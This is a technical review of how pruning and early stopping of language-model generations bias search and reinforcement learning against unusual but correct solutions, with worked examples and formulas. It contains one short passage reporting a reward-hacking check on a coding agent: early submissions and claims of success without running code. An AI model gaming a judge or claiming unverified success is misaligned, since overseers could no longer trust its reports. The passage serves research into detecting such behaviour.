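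Xie and colleagues correct the labels in two stages. First, a language model checks each successful continuation for signs that it revised the step being labelled, and if it did, the continuation no longer counts as evidence that the step is correct. Then they train the reward model repeatedly, replacing labels that differ greatly from its scores with those scores. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step, the average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions) rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and to 57.4 after the second.

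The first correction can be wrong for a pruning rule. If a model usually notices a mistake and recovers, the prefix has a high true value and is worth finishing, but the corrected label marks it as bad. A scorer that gets better at judging whether a step is correct can therefore get worse at predicting whether its prefix will succeed. Xie and colleagues tested their reward model on choosing among finished answers, where the difference between the two matters much less.

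A low label on a correct step is accurate if the model being pruned also writes the continuations and really can't finish the route. Finishing that prefix would be a waste. The label becomes an error when a different model writes the continuations, or when the generating model has since improved.

### Easy and hard paths

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a step scorer can eliminate a hard but correct path even when it is given the exact average success rate of every step. The paper models reasoning as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a statement, such as an equation. From each statement, the model moves to one of up to *M* likely next statements, each with a probability of roughly 1/*M*, or occasionally to an unlikely one with a probability far below 1/*M*². A path is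 *hard* if it includes at least one unlikely step, and *easy* otherwise.

The result needs several further assumptions:

- For a random question of a given type, the chance that a valid path is correct is proportional to how often the model takes it.
- The scorer rates a step by its average success over all questions of that type, without seeing the particular question.
- For the question at hand, only hard paths are correct, and they branch off from an easy path at some shared statement.

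At that branching point, the easy step always scores higher than the hard one, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring step can choose the hard one only if none of its candidates is an easy step. Generating more candidates therefore makes losing the correct path more likely. If each draw has a ¼ chance of producing an easy step, a single draw contains no easy step 75% of the time, but 11 draws contain none only 4% of the time. Bu and colleagues state the result for beam search too. A beam with several places could keep the hard path for a while, but the same scorer would rank the easy one higher at the end.

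In a small simulation, the easy path was right for about 73% of questions, and one of three hard paths was right for the rest. A path is invalid if it never reaches the required end state.

| How the program chose a path | Easy | Hard | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| Best of 15 at each step | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Best of 15 finished paths | 21.0% | 7.3% | 71.7% |
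| Random choice at each step, weighted by score | 17.2% | 36.1% | 46.7% |

Choosing the best step eliminated every invalid path and nearly every hard one. This is a large improvement on any average measure, but questions that need a hard path became almost unsolvable. In the third row, where the scorer ranked finished paths, the mix of paths hardly changed, although the theory predicts a bias towards easy paths there too. Weighted random choice (last row) kept hard paths, but nearly half of its results were invalid.

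The theorem depends heavily on its first assumption, which makes rare paths less reliable by definition. One of the paper's illustrations doesn't satisfy this assumption. A model can decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing digits from left to right, which is the easy path, or by doing the arithmetic, which is the hard one. Only the arithmetic works for both this question and whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0, so a scorer with exact averages over the two questions would rate the arithmetic higher. Real value estimators also take the question as input, and can learn that some questions need the harder method. The theorem applies to the extent that they fail to learn this. Bu and colleagues warn against applying it directly to large models.

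### Scorers that accept wrong steps and reject right ones

Existing process reward models are far more likely to accept a wrong step than to reject a right one. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a solution with one wrong step usually has many correct ones. A reward model trained on each step separately learns that most steps are correct. On a benchmark of step-level errors, a leading 7-billion-parameter reward model accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected 4.3% of the correct ones.

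Accepting wrong steps can also cause false futility when a rule keeps a fixed number of prefixes, because each overrated prefix takes a place that a correct one could have had.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the scorer to rank pairs of steps that follow the same prefix, one right and one wrong. To create more pairs, they use a later step from the same solution as the wrong next step. PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps rejected to 12.7%. If a rule discarded a solution at its first rejected step, and errors at different steps were independent, it would discard 36% of correct ten-step solutions with the original scorer and 74% with PRISM. At other thresholds, PRISM balanced the two errors better than the original scorer did, so a pruning rule could use a more lenient threshold.

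The extra training pairs could still lower the scores of some unusual solutions, because they teach the scorer to mark down a later step that comes too soon, even if it is true. A solution that guesses the answer first and then proves it, or that skips the expected intermediate steps, might get a low score for that reason alone. Agrawal and colleagues don't test this.

They argue that rejecting correct work matters less than accepting wrong work, and prove it for best-of-N selection with a scorer that marks each answer right or wrong. If the success rate is *p* and the scorer accepts a share α of the wrong answers but all of the right ones, then accuracy can't exceed

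p / (p + (1 − p)α),

however many answers the model generates. With *p* = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the ceiling is 46%. If the scorer instead accepts no wrong answers but rejects some right ones, accuracy still approaches 100%, because eventually a right answer gets through. In guided beam search, PRISM did improve accuracy on mathematics and coding problems despite rejecting more correct steps.

The proof assumes that every correct answer has some chance of being accepted. If the model can solve a question only through reasoning that the scorer always rejects, generating more answers doesn't help. The theorem therefore offers reassurance about scattered errors, but not about errors concentrated on one kind of reasoning.

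### Searches that keep only dead ends

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain how a search can lose every prefix that could still succeed. In their model, a prefix's score is its true value plus a bias of limited size plus random noise. Call a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer, and a dead end otherwise. Suppose there are *m* viable prefixes and *n* dead ends, the noise has standard deviation σ, and no viable prefix leads any dead end by more than Γ before the noise. If the search keeps only the top prefix, then for any number λ

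P(dead end kept) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^m × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^n].

The first factor is the chance that the noise on every viable prefix stays below λ. The second is the chance that the noise on at least one dead end exceeds Γ + λ. If both happen, a dead end scores higher than every viable prefix.

Suppose a fairly good scorer rates one viable prefix, on average, two standard deviations above each of 15 dead ends. The formula shows that at least one dead end will outscore the viable prefix at least 20% of the time, and the exact figure in this model is about 40%. With 63 dead ends, it is 62%. Any particular dead end would rarely score that high by luck, but the search keeps whichever prefix scores highest, so more dead ends make an error more likely. Correct routes that the model seldom finds are the most likely to be discarded, because they have few viable prefixes and many competing ones.

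The search chooses which prefixes to keep at every step and can't recover one it has dropped, so the risk of losing a correct prefix adds up, as it does with repeated checks. Joo and Klabjan assume that the scorer's noise doesn't increase with solution length, so in their analysis the risk comes from the number of selections.

Yu and colleagues found this kind of failure in real searches with two 7-billion-parameter models. They sampled 4 continuations from every candidate prefix on grade-school problems and 16 on harder ones, and called a prefix valid if at least one continuation was right. Of the searches that failed to solve a problem, 77% to 89% had at some point discarded every valid prefix they had. These failures were most common when few of the candidates were valid. A prefix counts as valid even if 15 of its 16 continuations fail, so a low score may have been justified. But each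 search kept 8 of 64 candidates, and the problem stayed unsolved because all 8 were invalid.

Choosing survivors at random, with probabilities that rose with the score, increased the share of selection steps that kept a valid prefix by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. The largest gains came on difficulty levels missing from the training data, where the scores were presumably least reliable.

### How much a wider beam helps

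Keeping more prefixes lowers the risk, because more dead ends must then outrank the viable prefix for it to be discarded. In the example with 15 dead ends, keeping the top four instead of the top one reduces the chance of losing the viable prefix from 40% to 11%. But if the scorer underrates this prefix by one standard deviation because the route is unfamiliar, the risk when keeping four is 39%, almost the same as the 40% risk when keeping one with an unbiased scorer.

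Joo and Klabjan also assume that noise is independent between prefixes, but real scorers probably make similar errors on similar text. If so, similar overrated dead ends can fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan therefore add a penalty for keeping prefixes whose activations in the reward model are close together. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy over ordinary reward-guided beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points, depending on the generator and the number of prefixes. Diversity doesn't help without a good score, since Bi and colleagues found that pruning by similarity alone did worse than chance. Even a varied beam may omit an unusual correct prefix.

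He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove an upper limit on the loss. Their search ranks prefixes by the model's own probabilities, estimated from *N* samples of the next token at each prefix, and first filters out tokens that seem too unlikely. With *b* places in the beam, the chance that the best response passes the filter but loses its place is at most

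(2C/b) × e^(−κ²N/(48C)),

where *C* is 1 divided by the lowest probability that the model gives to any token of the best response, and κ measures how far that response is ahead of its rivals. Doubling the beam width halves the limit. The reason is simple: if on average half a rival outranks the best prefix, the chance that eight or more do is at most 0.5/8, or 6%.

The guarantee doesn't cover correct but improbable routes. It assumes that at every length, the best response is more probable per token than any other prefix, by a margin of at least κ. An improbable route violates this as soon as it diverges from the usual one. He et al. prove that without some such assumption, a beam of width one can lose the best route at least three-quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws. The practical version of their filter removes any token that comes up less than 30% as often as the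 most common one. If the usual next token has a probability of 0.6 and the unusual one 0.05, the filter will nearly always remove the unusual one, and more samples make its removal more likely.

The guarantee also takes effect only above about 14,000 samples per prefix when *C* = 20 and κ = 0.5. Developers who can read the model's probabilities directly wouldn't have to estimate them by sampling.

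Assuming that the correct path is the likely one, He and colleagues conclude that more sampling keeps the best path from being discarded. Bu and colleagues assume that the correct path isn't the likely one, and conclude that more sampling causes the hard path to be discarded. The two results don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

### Whether unusual prefixes are simply wrong

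One argument for discarding unusual text first is that most of it is unusual because something has gone wrong, and there is good support for this. In a case constructed by He and colleagues, beam search without a filter for unlikely tokens loses the correct answer at least half the time, because those tokens crowd it out of the beam. Filtering them greatly reduces the number of samples the search needs. In Bu and colleagues' simulation, 70% of the paths taken without any selection were invalid.

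In the running example, 15 of the 100 unusual generations (15%) would succeed, compared with 285 of the 900 usual ones (32%). A rule that discarded every unusual generation would remove 10% of the generations but only 5% of the successes, which is better than discarding at random. This may be a good rule for someone who only wants right answers with the least compute.

But a lower average success rate for unusual methods justifies only a lower average estimate. It doesn't justify estimating 3% for prefixes that have a 12% chance of success, which a rule with a 5% threshold would then wrongly discard. The argument also doesn't apply to questions that have no usual solution. It is weakest when the surviving generations become training data, because a model that sees few examples of a rare method may stop using it.

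It is unknown how often real pruning rules make this mistake. A search found no studies that measure false futility separately for different kinds of reasoning. Yu and colleagues provide the nearest evidence, but they sort failures by problem difficulty and the scarcity of valid prefixes rather than by kind of reasoning, and a hard problem can have an entirely standard solution. They also used older 7-billion-parameter models. To measure the error directly, researchers could let a random sample of the discarded generations finish, sort all the correct solutions by method, and compare the loss rates. About a thousand complete generations would be enough to detect a loss as lopsided as 9 in 15.

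## How early stopping changes what a model learns

If a pruning rule discards 9 of every 15 successful generations that take an unusual route, a model trained on the survivors sees few examples of that route and uses it less. The next batch then contains fewer of these successes, and the rule discards most of them too. How fast the route disappears depends on what the training method does with discarded generations and how it treats rare solutions without pruning.

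### The distribution of the survivors

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model writes output *y*, and *s*(*y*) the chance that *y* survives pruning. The model both writes *y* and gets to keep it with probability *p*(*y*)*s*(*y*). Dividing by the total over all outputs gives the distribution of the survivors:

q(y) = p(y)s(y) / Σ p(y′)s(y′).

A model trained to imitate the outputs that survive moves towards *q*. If it imitates only the correct ones, the same formula applies with the sum taken over correct outputs. Only relative survival rates affect *q*, so a rule that discarded half of every kind of correct output would halve the training data and leave *q* unchanged.

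In the running example, 279 of the 285 usual successes survive, a rate of 0.979, and 6 of the 15 unusual ones, a rate of 0.40. The unusual share of successes therefore falls from 5% to

0.05 × 0.40 / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.979) = 2.1%.

If each new model copies the surviving successes exactly and the survival rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of an unusual success by 0.40/0.979, or about 0.41. The share of unusual successes falls to 0.87% after two rounds, 0.36% after three, 0.15% after four and 0.06% after five. At 0.06%, a model that produces 300 successes per round would write an unusual one about once every six rounds.

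Several things would slow this down. Real updates rarely copy the survivors exactly. If each round moved the model only a tenth of the way towards them, the unusual share would still be 3.7% after five rounds, but would fall to about 0.2% after fifty. Many training methods also penalise drift from a starting model, which pulls the share back towards 5%. Developers can add older solutions, or ones written by people, to the training data. Practice on the usual route may also improve skills, such as algebra, that the unusual route needs.

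Retraining the value estimate could help or hurt. If the retraining uses only generations that finished, it includes fewer unusual successes each round and is less likely to correct the estimate's mistake.

### Discarded rollouts: ignored or scored as failures

The survivor formula doesn't fully describe GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers. Xu and colleagues' ARROL removes stopped rollouts from the group, while ESPO keeps them and scores them as failures.

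Suppose the 1,000 generations in the example form one large GRPO group. The last two columns below show the average advantage over all would-be successes of each kind, counting zero for any that the method ignores. Values can be compared only within a row, because the rows use different numbers of rollouts.

| Discarded rollouts | Finished success | Failure | Usual would-be success, average | Unusual would-be success, average |
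|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.53 | −0.65 | +1.53 | +1.53 |
| Ignored | +0.87 | −1.15 | +0.85 | +0.35 |
| Scored as failures | +1.58 | −0.63 | +1.54 | +0.25 |

Ignoring the discarded rollouts raises the comparison group's success rate from 30% to 57%, so each success gets a smaller advantage and each failure a more negative one. A perfect rule would discard every failure and leave only successes. Every advantage would then be zero, so the rule would be useless for training.

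Scoring discarded rollouts as failures avoids that problem, but it trains the model against the successes that the rule stopped. The average advantage for a kind of success is negative when its survival rate is below the group's measured success rate. In the example, the measured success rate is 28.5%, so training still weakly reinforces unusual successes, which survive 40% of the time. On an easy prompt with a measured success rate of 80%, training would discourage a kind of success that survives 70% of the time.

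These averages describe finished solutions, but the first few lines of the unusual route also appear in its failures, so the model's tendency to start down that route depends on all 100 unusual rollouts. In this example, GRPO discourages the route even without pruning, because the route succeeds only 15% of the time and the group as a whole succeeds 30% of the time. The sum of the unusual rollouts' advantages, divided by the group size, is −0.033. It stays the same if the method ignores discarded rollouts, but scoring them as failures changes it to −0.050, which makes the effect about 50% stronger.

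GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, but if the software deletes rollouts *after* computing the advantages, the remaining ones no longer do. *GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of the update, in which every output outside the retained group changes in probability by the same proportion, whatever its quality. If the software deletes mostly failures, the remaining advantages have a positive sum, and all those other outputs become less likely, including correct ones that the model did not sample. Deleting successes has the opposite effect. Deng and colleagues cancel the shift by recentring the remaining advantages.

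A third option, used in *Divergent Paths*, is to score a stopped rollout with its predicted outcome, so that a rollout stopped early can still count as a success. Wrong predictions then produce wrong rewards. The aggressive setting saved 63% of the computation, but the trained agent improved only about half as much as with ordinary GRPO.

### Hard prompts and long outputs

A GRPO group provides a training signal only if its rewards differ. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, 16 rollouts contain at least one success 56% of the time. If the stopping rule discards 60% of the successes on such prompts, the chance that at least one survives drops to 28%. About half of the useful groups disappear, although the rule may discard almost no successes on easier prompts. The model then improves on prompts it can already solve and gets little practice on the rest.

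Dropping a hard prompt loses no training signal if every run in its group would have failed anyway. *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) stops entire groups on this basis. Its agent carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation, with eight runs per task. If the eight sequences of actions are nearly identical after ten steps, the method stops all eight runs and leaves the group out of the update. In a test on 100 groups, it stopped 21. All the runs failed in 10 of those groups and all succeeded in 7, so these 17 would have provided no training signal under ordinary GRPO either. The other 4 had mixed results and would have been useful. In each of them, all eight runs began with the same drawer-by-drawer search, so they looked alike early on.

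A rule that checks repeatedly makes long outputs rarer, because a longer output has to pass more checks. Suppose the rule checks every 500 tokens and each check has an independent 2% chance of wrongly stopping a success. A 2,000-token success survives its four checks 92% of the time, but a 20,000-token success survives its forty only 45% of the time. If successes were split evenly between these two lengths before pruning, about a third of the surviving ones would be long. Correlated errors would make the difference smaller. A rule that checks only once, as ARROL does at 512 tokens, avoids this bias, although its estimates may still be biased towards outputs that make quick progress.

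On complex prompts, correct responses tend to be longer, so a model trained only on the responses that weren't stopped early could learn to answer these prompts too soon.

### Rare solutions in ordinary training

Reinforcement learning can make rare solutions less likely even without pruning. In *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, Hong, Yu and Pan (2026) sampled 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from a 7-billion-parameter model, then measured how the probability of each correct solution changed over 300 steps of GRPO.

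The two most likely correct answers to each problem became about 1.6 times as probable, while the two least likely fell to about 0.3 times their original probability. Hong and colleagues also tracked "endangered" answers, which were the only one or two correct answers sampled for a problem. These fell to about 0.4 times their original probability, which is worrying because the model had few or no other ways to solve those problems.

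They explain this by noting that probabilities must add up to 1, so when an update raises the probability of the sampled successes, the probability of every other output must fall. In their model, the probability of an unsampled solution is divided by 1 + α, where α measures how much the update raises the sampled ones. If the sampled successes hold 10% of the probability and the update doubles their weight, α is 0.1 and every other output loses about 9% of its probability. Ten such updates would cut an unsampled solution's probability to 39% of its original value.

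The experiment supports this mechanism only indirectly. Hong and colleagues write that training used the same fixed pool that the tracked answers came from, but the formula applies to solutions that training never samples. The least likely answers are probably also the longest, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. The model may also express the same method in different words, so a drop in the probability of one exact text doesn't show that the method has disappeared.

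*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about training with a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The first, selection bias, is that a correct solution is more likely to gain probability if it started out more probable. The second, reinforcement bias, is that if every correct solution is known during training, each gains probability in proportion to its starting probability.

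They blame both results for the loss of diversity, but the second doesn't change the mix of correct solutions. If a common solution goes from 20% to 40% and a rare one from 1% to 2%, the common one is still 20 times as likely. The mix changes because of selection. At the original rates, the common solution appears at least once in 16 rollouts 97% of the time, and the rare one only 15% of the time. A pruning rule that keeps only 40% of rollouts with the rare solution would lower its chance to about 6%.

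Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update goes ahead without seeing a rare kind of success. Let μ be the success rate on a prompt, τ the probability of a rare success and *N* the group size. The chance that a group has mixed rewards but no rare success is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the chance that no rollout is a rare success. The other terms remove the cases in which every rollout is a common success or every rollout fails, since those produce no update.

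The table applies this to the running example, where μ is 0.3 and τ is 0.015. The last column adds the pruning rule and scores discarded rollouts as failures, which lowers μ to 0.285 and τ to 0.006.

| Group size | Misses the unusual route, no pruning | Misses it, with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 83% | 88% |
| 16 | 78% | 90% |
| 32 | 62% | 82% |
| 128 | 14% | 46% |

At typical group sizes, most of the problem exists before pruning. Very small groups miss the unusual route less often, but only because so many of them produce no update. Pruning has the largest effect on large groups, which would otherwise be big enough to include rare successes.

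Plyusov and colleagues also show that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of unsampled correct answers falls. Researchers often measure this narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* outputs is right. At large *k*, it depends on solutions the model rarely produces. In their experiments, GRPO with groups of 8 did better on single attempts than GRPO with groups of 2, but worse on pass@256. To counter this, Plyusov and colleagues gave less weight to groups in which most rollouts succeed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% without extra rollouts.

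A fall in diversity during pruned training is therefore weak evidence against the pruning rule. Measuring the rule's own effect takes at least three otherwise identical training runs: one without pruning, one that discards the same number of rollouts at random, and one that uses the rule. The random run controls for group size, since pruning leaves smaller groups and so changes how often a group contains no rare successes. Li and colleagues compared ESPO with both alternatives, but they measured only accuracy, not how often the model used each method.

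### Repeated filtering

Experiments on synthetic data show more clearly what selection does over many rounds. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained simple word-prediction models on two books, Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each model's output served as the training text for the next, for 12 generations. Le then counted how many of the original text's rarer words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) still appeared.

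| How each generation's text was selected | Rare words left, Darwin | Rare words left, Melville |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 20% | 18% |
| Random half | 20% | 18% |
| Likely under the model that wrote it | 24% | 21% |
| Likely under a reference model | 2% | 1% |
| Favouring rare words | 56% | 44% |

Discarding text at random did no extra harm, as the survivor formula predicts when *s*(*y*) is the same for all text. Selecting text that scored as plausible under a reference model removed nearly all the rare words. Selecting by the writing model's own probabilities was slightly better than random here, so favouring likely text isn't always harmful. In a small neural network, however, keeping the likeliest half sped up the loss of rare words. Favouring rare words preserved more of them but made the models worse at predicting the original book.

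Even without selection, four in five rare words disappeared. Le shows that chance alone explains this, because a word that doesn't appear in one generation's text can't appear in the next. Fresh human text stops the decline. When it made up 10% of each generation's unfiltered training text, the Darwin models kept 49% of the rare words, and at 30% they kept 75%. A language model that restarted from its pretrained weights each generation kept 59% after ten generations, compared with the 33% predicted by chance. Reinforcement learning also starts from pretrained weights, which may protect rare methods in a similar way, but Le's experiments measure vocabulary rather than reasoning.

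Keeping all the old data doesn't always prevent a loss of variety. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a bell-shaped distribution that is repeatedly refitted to its own samples together with all earlier data. With 200 samples per round and no selection, the theory implies that the distribution keeps about 99% of its original variance in the long run. If each round instead adds only the samples closest to some preferred point, the variance shrinks towards zero. The original data remain, but as an ever smaller share of the total.

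The proof assumes that the selector always prefers the same point. A value estimate would nearly meet this assumption if it gave its highest scores to one standard style of solution, but not if it rated several styles fairly.

By contrast, filtering by correctness alone removes every wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, so if 5% of correct answers were unusual before filtering, 5% still are afterwards. In the survivor formula, *s*(*y*) is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) starts from this filtered distribution.

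They argue that diversity is lost because of how training approximates this target. Ordinary reinforcement learning in effect minimises the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for writing outputs outside the target but barely penalises it for omitting some of the outputs within it. If usual successes made up 95% of the target, a model that wrote only those would incur a penalty of log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. The forward KL divergence penalises omissions instead, and would be infinite for the same model.

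Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of objectives between these two to train a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Objectives near the forward end gave the best pass@256 of the methods compared. Those near the reverse end matched ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. The model trained with GRPO beat the starting model on single attempts but had fallen behind it by 16 attempts.

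A better training objective can't undo biased pruning, however. If the stopping rule has already cut the share of unusual generations to 2.1%, a model that perfectly reproduces the remaining generations will also produce unusual ones 2.1% of the time.

### When discarding rollouts helps

Removing rollouts can also make training more effective. Xu and colleagues rely on a result that, with rewards of 0 or 1, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct rollouts in the group. The signal is strongest when half are correct. If only 1 rollout in 16 is correct, discarding 8 of the 15 failures raises *p*(1 − *p*) from 0.059 to 0.109.

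If the value estimates are accurate, pruning provably brings a group closer to the desired balance, up to an error that includes a term for chance. For a group of 16 at 95% confidence, that term alone is 0.35, so the theorem guarantees little for any single group, and the benefit has to come from the average over many groups.

ARROL may protect some unusual successes. On easy prompts it drops likely successes, so it tends to keep correct solutions that the estimate underrates. On hard prompts it drops likely failures, so it tends to discard such solutions.

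Zhai and Wang point to a simpler benefit, which is larger updates. Rollouts with zero advantage shrink the update because they add nothing to it but still count in the average. Their method cut the share of such rollouts from about 40% to 28%, which should make the average gradient 1.2 times as large, and they measured 1.16 times. Performance on new tasks also improved slightly. But a larger gradient is much like a higher learning rate, which developers could choose without discarding anything.

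GRPODropout discards the *most* typical successes. Deng and colleagues start from a formula for how much each rollout changes the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are:

(advantage / group size) × (surprisal − entropy).

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a rollout's probability, and its average over all outputs is the entropy. Reinforcing a success therefore makes the outputs less varied if it was more probable than average, and more varied if it was improbable. The method removes some of the probable successes from each update, but only after all the rollouts have finished, so it saves no generation time.

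Across three models, the method left out 12% of the rollouts in groups that had a learning signal. Entropy at the end of training was several times higher than with ordinary GRPO, and average scores rose slightly. Higher entropy doesn't prove that the model kept more ways to reach a correct answer, since wrong answers can be varied too. The formula shows why which rollouts are left out matters more than how many. A pruning rule that discards unusual successes removes the updates that would have increased variety.

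### Rewards predicted before the rollout ends

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped every rollout after 40 turns and trained only on predicted rewards. They trained a 9-billion-parameter coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Before training, a stronger model wrote scoring criteria for each task by comparing earlier attempts whose test results were known. During training, a cheaper model scored each stopped rollout against these criteria. A rollout's advantage was its score minus the group's average.

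On held-out issues, the agent solved 51.6%, compared with 49.7% for an agent trained on complete rollouts and their test results, and 44.5% before training. It used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting those used for the earlier attempts and for writing the criteria. The published margins of error account only for the sampling of test answers, so the 1.9-point lead could come from differences between training runs. A third agent, which finished its rollouts but learned only from the first 40 turns, solved 49.8%, so using fewer turns for the update made no difference by itself.

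Hard prompts dropped out of training less often with predicted rewards. Training on test results discarded 34.3% of groups because all the rewards in them were the same, while training on predicted rewards discarded 9.9%. In about 40% of the groups used for training with predicted rewards, all eight rollouts would have solved the issue or all eight would have failed. In those groups, the agent learned to prefer some successes to others, or some failures to others, based on how the work looked after 40 turns.

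The predicted rewards were a rough guide to the real ones. When two rollouts in a group ended with different test results, the scores ranked them correctly 60.9% of the time, with ties counted as errors. Yao and colleagues suggest that some disagreements reflect good work that the tests don't reward, but others are presumably mistakes by the judge.

The agent's complete rollouts also became shorter during training, while those of both comparison agents became longer. Yao and colleagues measured this by letting rollouts continue past turn 40 without training on the later turns. The likely cause is the reward, since one comparison agent also learned only from the first 40 turns. The reward criteria favour progress that is visible by turn 40, which encourages efficient work but could also discourage slow, careful investigation.

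Yao and colleagues checked for reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the judge. An agent could do this by submitting early. The agent submitted within 40 turns in 27.1% of rollouts, compared with 32.7% for the agent trained on complete rollouts. The rate was 24.8% in the first half of the main training period and 23.9% in the second. The overall rate of 27.1% is higher than both, so if it also covers the extra training that followed, early submissions became more common at the end. An agent could also claim success without running any code, but this happened in only 0.4% to 0.6% of rollouts for every method. The researchers used a text search to find these claims, so they could have missed some, and neither check would detect work designed merely to look thorough.

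This method stops every rollout at turn 40 whatever its score, so it doesn't filter rollouts by score. Any bias against unusual work enters through the reward, whose criteria come from earlier attempts. An approach that none of those attempts used may score poorly even if it would have passed the tests, and training can't correct this error because it never runs the tests on new rollouts.

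## Correcting the training update for discarded generations

A pruning rule distorts training when it discards some kinds of successful generations more often than others. Developers can remove this distortion, on average, by letting a random sample of the generations the rule would discard run to the end, and giving each generation in the sample extra weight in the training update. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published its general form in 1952, for use in surveys.

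### Weighting by the chance of finishing

Let *z*ᵢ be what generation *i* would contribute to the update if it finished. This could be a count of 1 for a success, or a gradient. The software lets the generation finish with *continuation probability* *p*ᵢ, which it fixes before the outcome is known. Let *J*ᵢ be 1 if the generation finishes and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected update uses *J*ᵢ*z*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, and averaging over the random draw gives

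E[Jᵢzᵢ/pᵢ] = pᵢ × (zᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × 0
= zᵢ.

Summed over all generations, the weighted contributions therefore give an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that on average it equals what the developers would have got by finishing every generation. This holds even if the value estimate is badly wrong, because the continuation probability can depend on the prefix in any way. The probability only has to be known and above zero, and the draw must not depend on how the generation would have ended.

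In the running example, the rule flags 500 of 1,000 generations, including 15 of the 300 that would succeed. Nine of those 15 take the unusual route. Finishing a random 10% of the 500 yields 1.5 successes on average, and counting each as 10 brings the average total back to 15.

| Treatment of the 500 flagged generations | Usual successes counted, average | Unusual successes counted, average |
|---|---|---|
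| Finish all | 285 | 15 |
| Discard all | 279 | 6 |
| Finish 10%, no weights | 279.6 | 6.9 |
| Finish 10%, each with a weight of 10 | 285 | 15 |

Finishing a few flagged generations does little good without the weights, as the third row shows. With the weights, training gets the same update as it would without pruning, which still does little to reinforce rare solutions.

### The cost in variance

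The last row is correct only on average. Each flagged unusual success that finishes counts as 10, so the weighted count in any one batch is a multiple of 10 and can't equal the correct 9. The chance that none of the nine finishes is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and the chance that exactly one finishes is about the same.

For a single generation, the random draw adds a variance of *z*²(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is *z*² at a continuation probability of 50%, 9*z*² at 10% and 99*z*² at 1%. This noise averages out over many batches. In 100 batches like this one, the rule would flag 900 unusual successes, and their weighted count would have a standard deviation of 90, or 10%. The model changes over those batches, but the errors still largely cancel if each update is small. However, weighting doesn't restore the variety of the full batch, because counting one unusual success ten times still trains the model on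 only one of the nine solutions.

Developers can reduce the noise by letting the more promising flagged prefixes finish more often. Suppose the aim is to count successes, and a prefix has value *V* and *c* tokens left to generate. For a given token budget, the least noisy design sets the continuation probability *p* in proportion to √(*V*/*c*), so a prefix with a 12% chance of success continues twice as often as one with a 3% chance and as many tokens left. In the example, the 75 flagged unusual generations have a 12% chance, and the 425 flagged usual ones have a 1.4% chance. A rule that used these values could finish the same 50 generations on average and miss all nine unusual successes in 10% of batches instead of 39%. A rule that assigns every flagged prefix a 3% chance can't do this, but its update is still unbiased.

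Finishing a tenth of the flagged generations uses about a tenth of the tokens that pruning would have saved, but it can use up more than a tenth of the time saved, because in synchronous training the update can't start until the slowest rollout finishes.

Weighting cannot correct the update when flagged generations have zero probability of continuing. The formula would divide by zero, and no other weight would help, because the 500 finished generations look the same whether the rule stopped 15 successes or none. This problem affects any threshold rule that always stops what it flags, and any rule that always discards everything ranked below the top few. A tiny continuation probability is nearly as bad. At 0.1%, all 15 flagged successes would be stopped in 98.5% of batches, and in most of the others a single success would get a weight of 1,000.

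### ARROL: random survival without weights

ARROL, the GRPO pruning method from Xu and colleagues, already decides at random which rollouts finish. Its quality head, a two-layer network that reads the model's internal activations, scores each rollout at 512 tokens. In a test on 4,000 rollouts, the link between the head's score and the final result stopped getting stronger at about that length. ARROL sorts the scores into 128 bins and uses the past results in each bin to turn a score into an estimated chance of success, *q*. The rollout then survives with probability

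0.5 + δ + 0.5 × (0.5 − q),

restricted to a range that starts above zero. The software adjusts δ so that half of the rollouts survive on average.

To balance right and wrong answers on a hard prompt, ARROL has to keep more of the generations that are likely to succeed, but the published formula always gives a higher *q* a lower chance of survival. For a 4-billion-parameter model, however, the measured share of right answers was 40% with ARROL and 32% with random pruning, so the software presumably reverses the preference when right answers are scarce.

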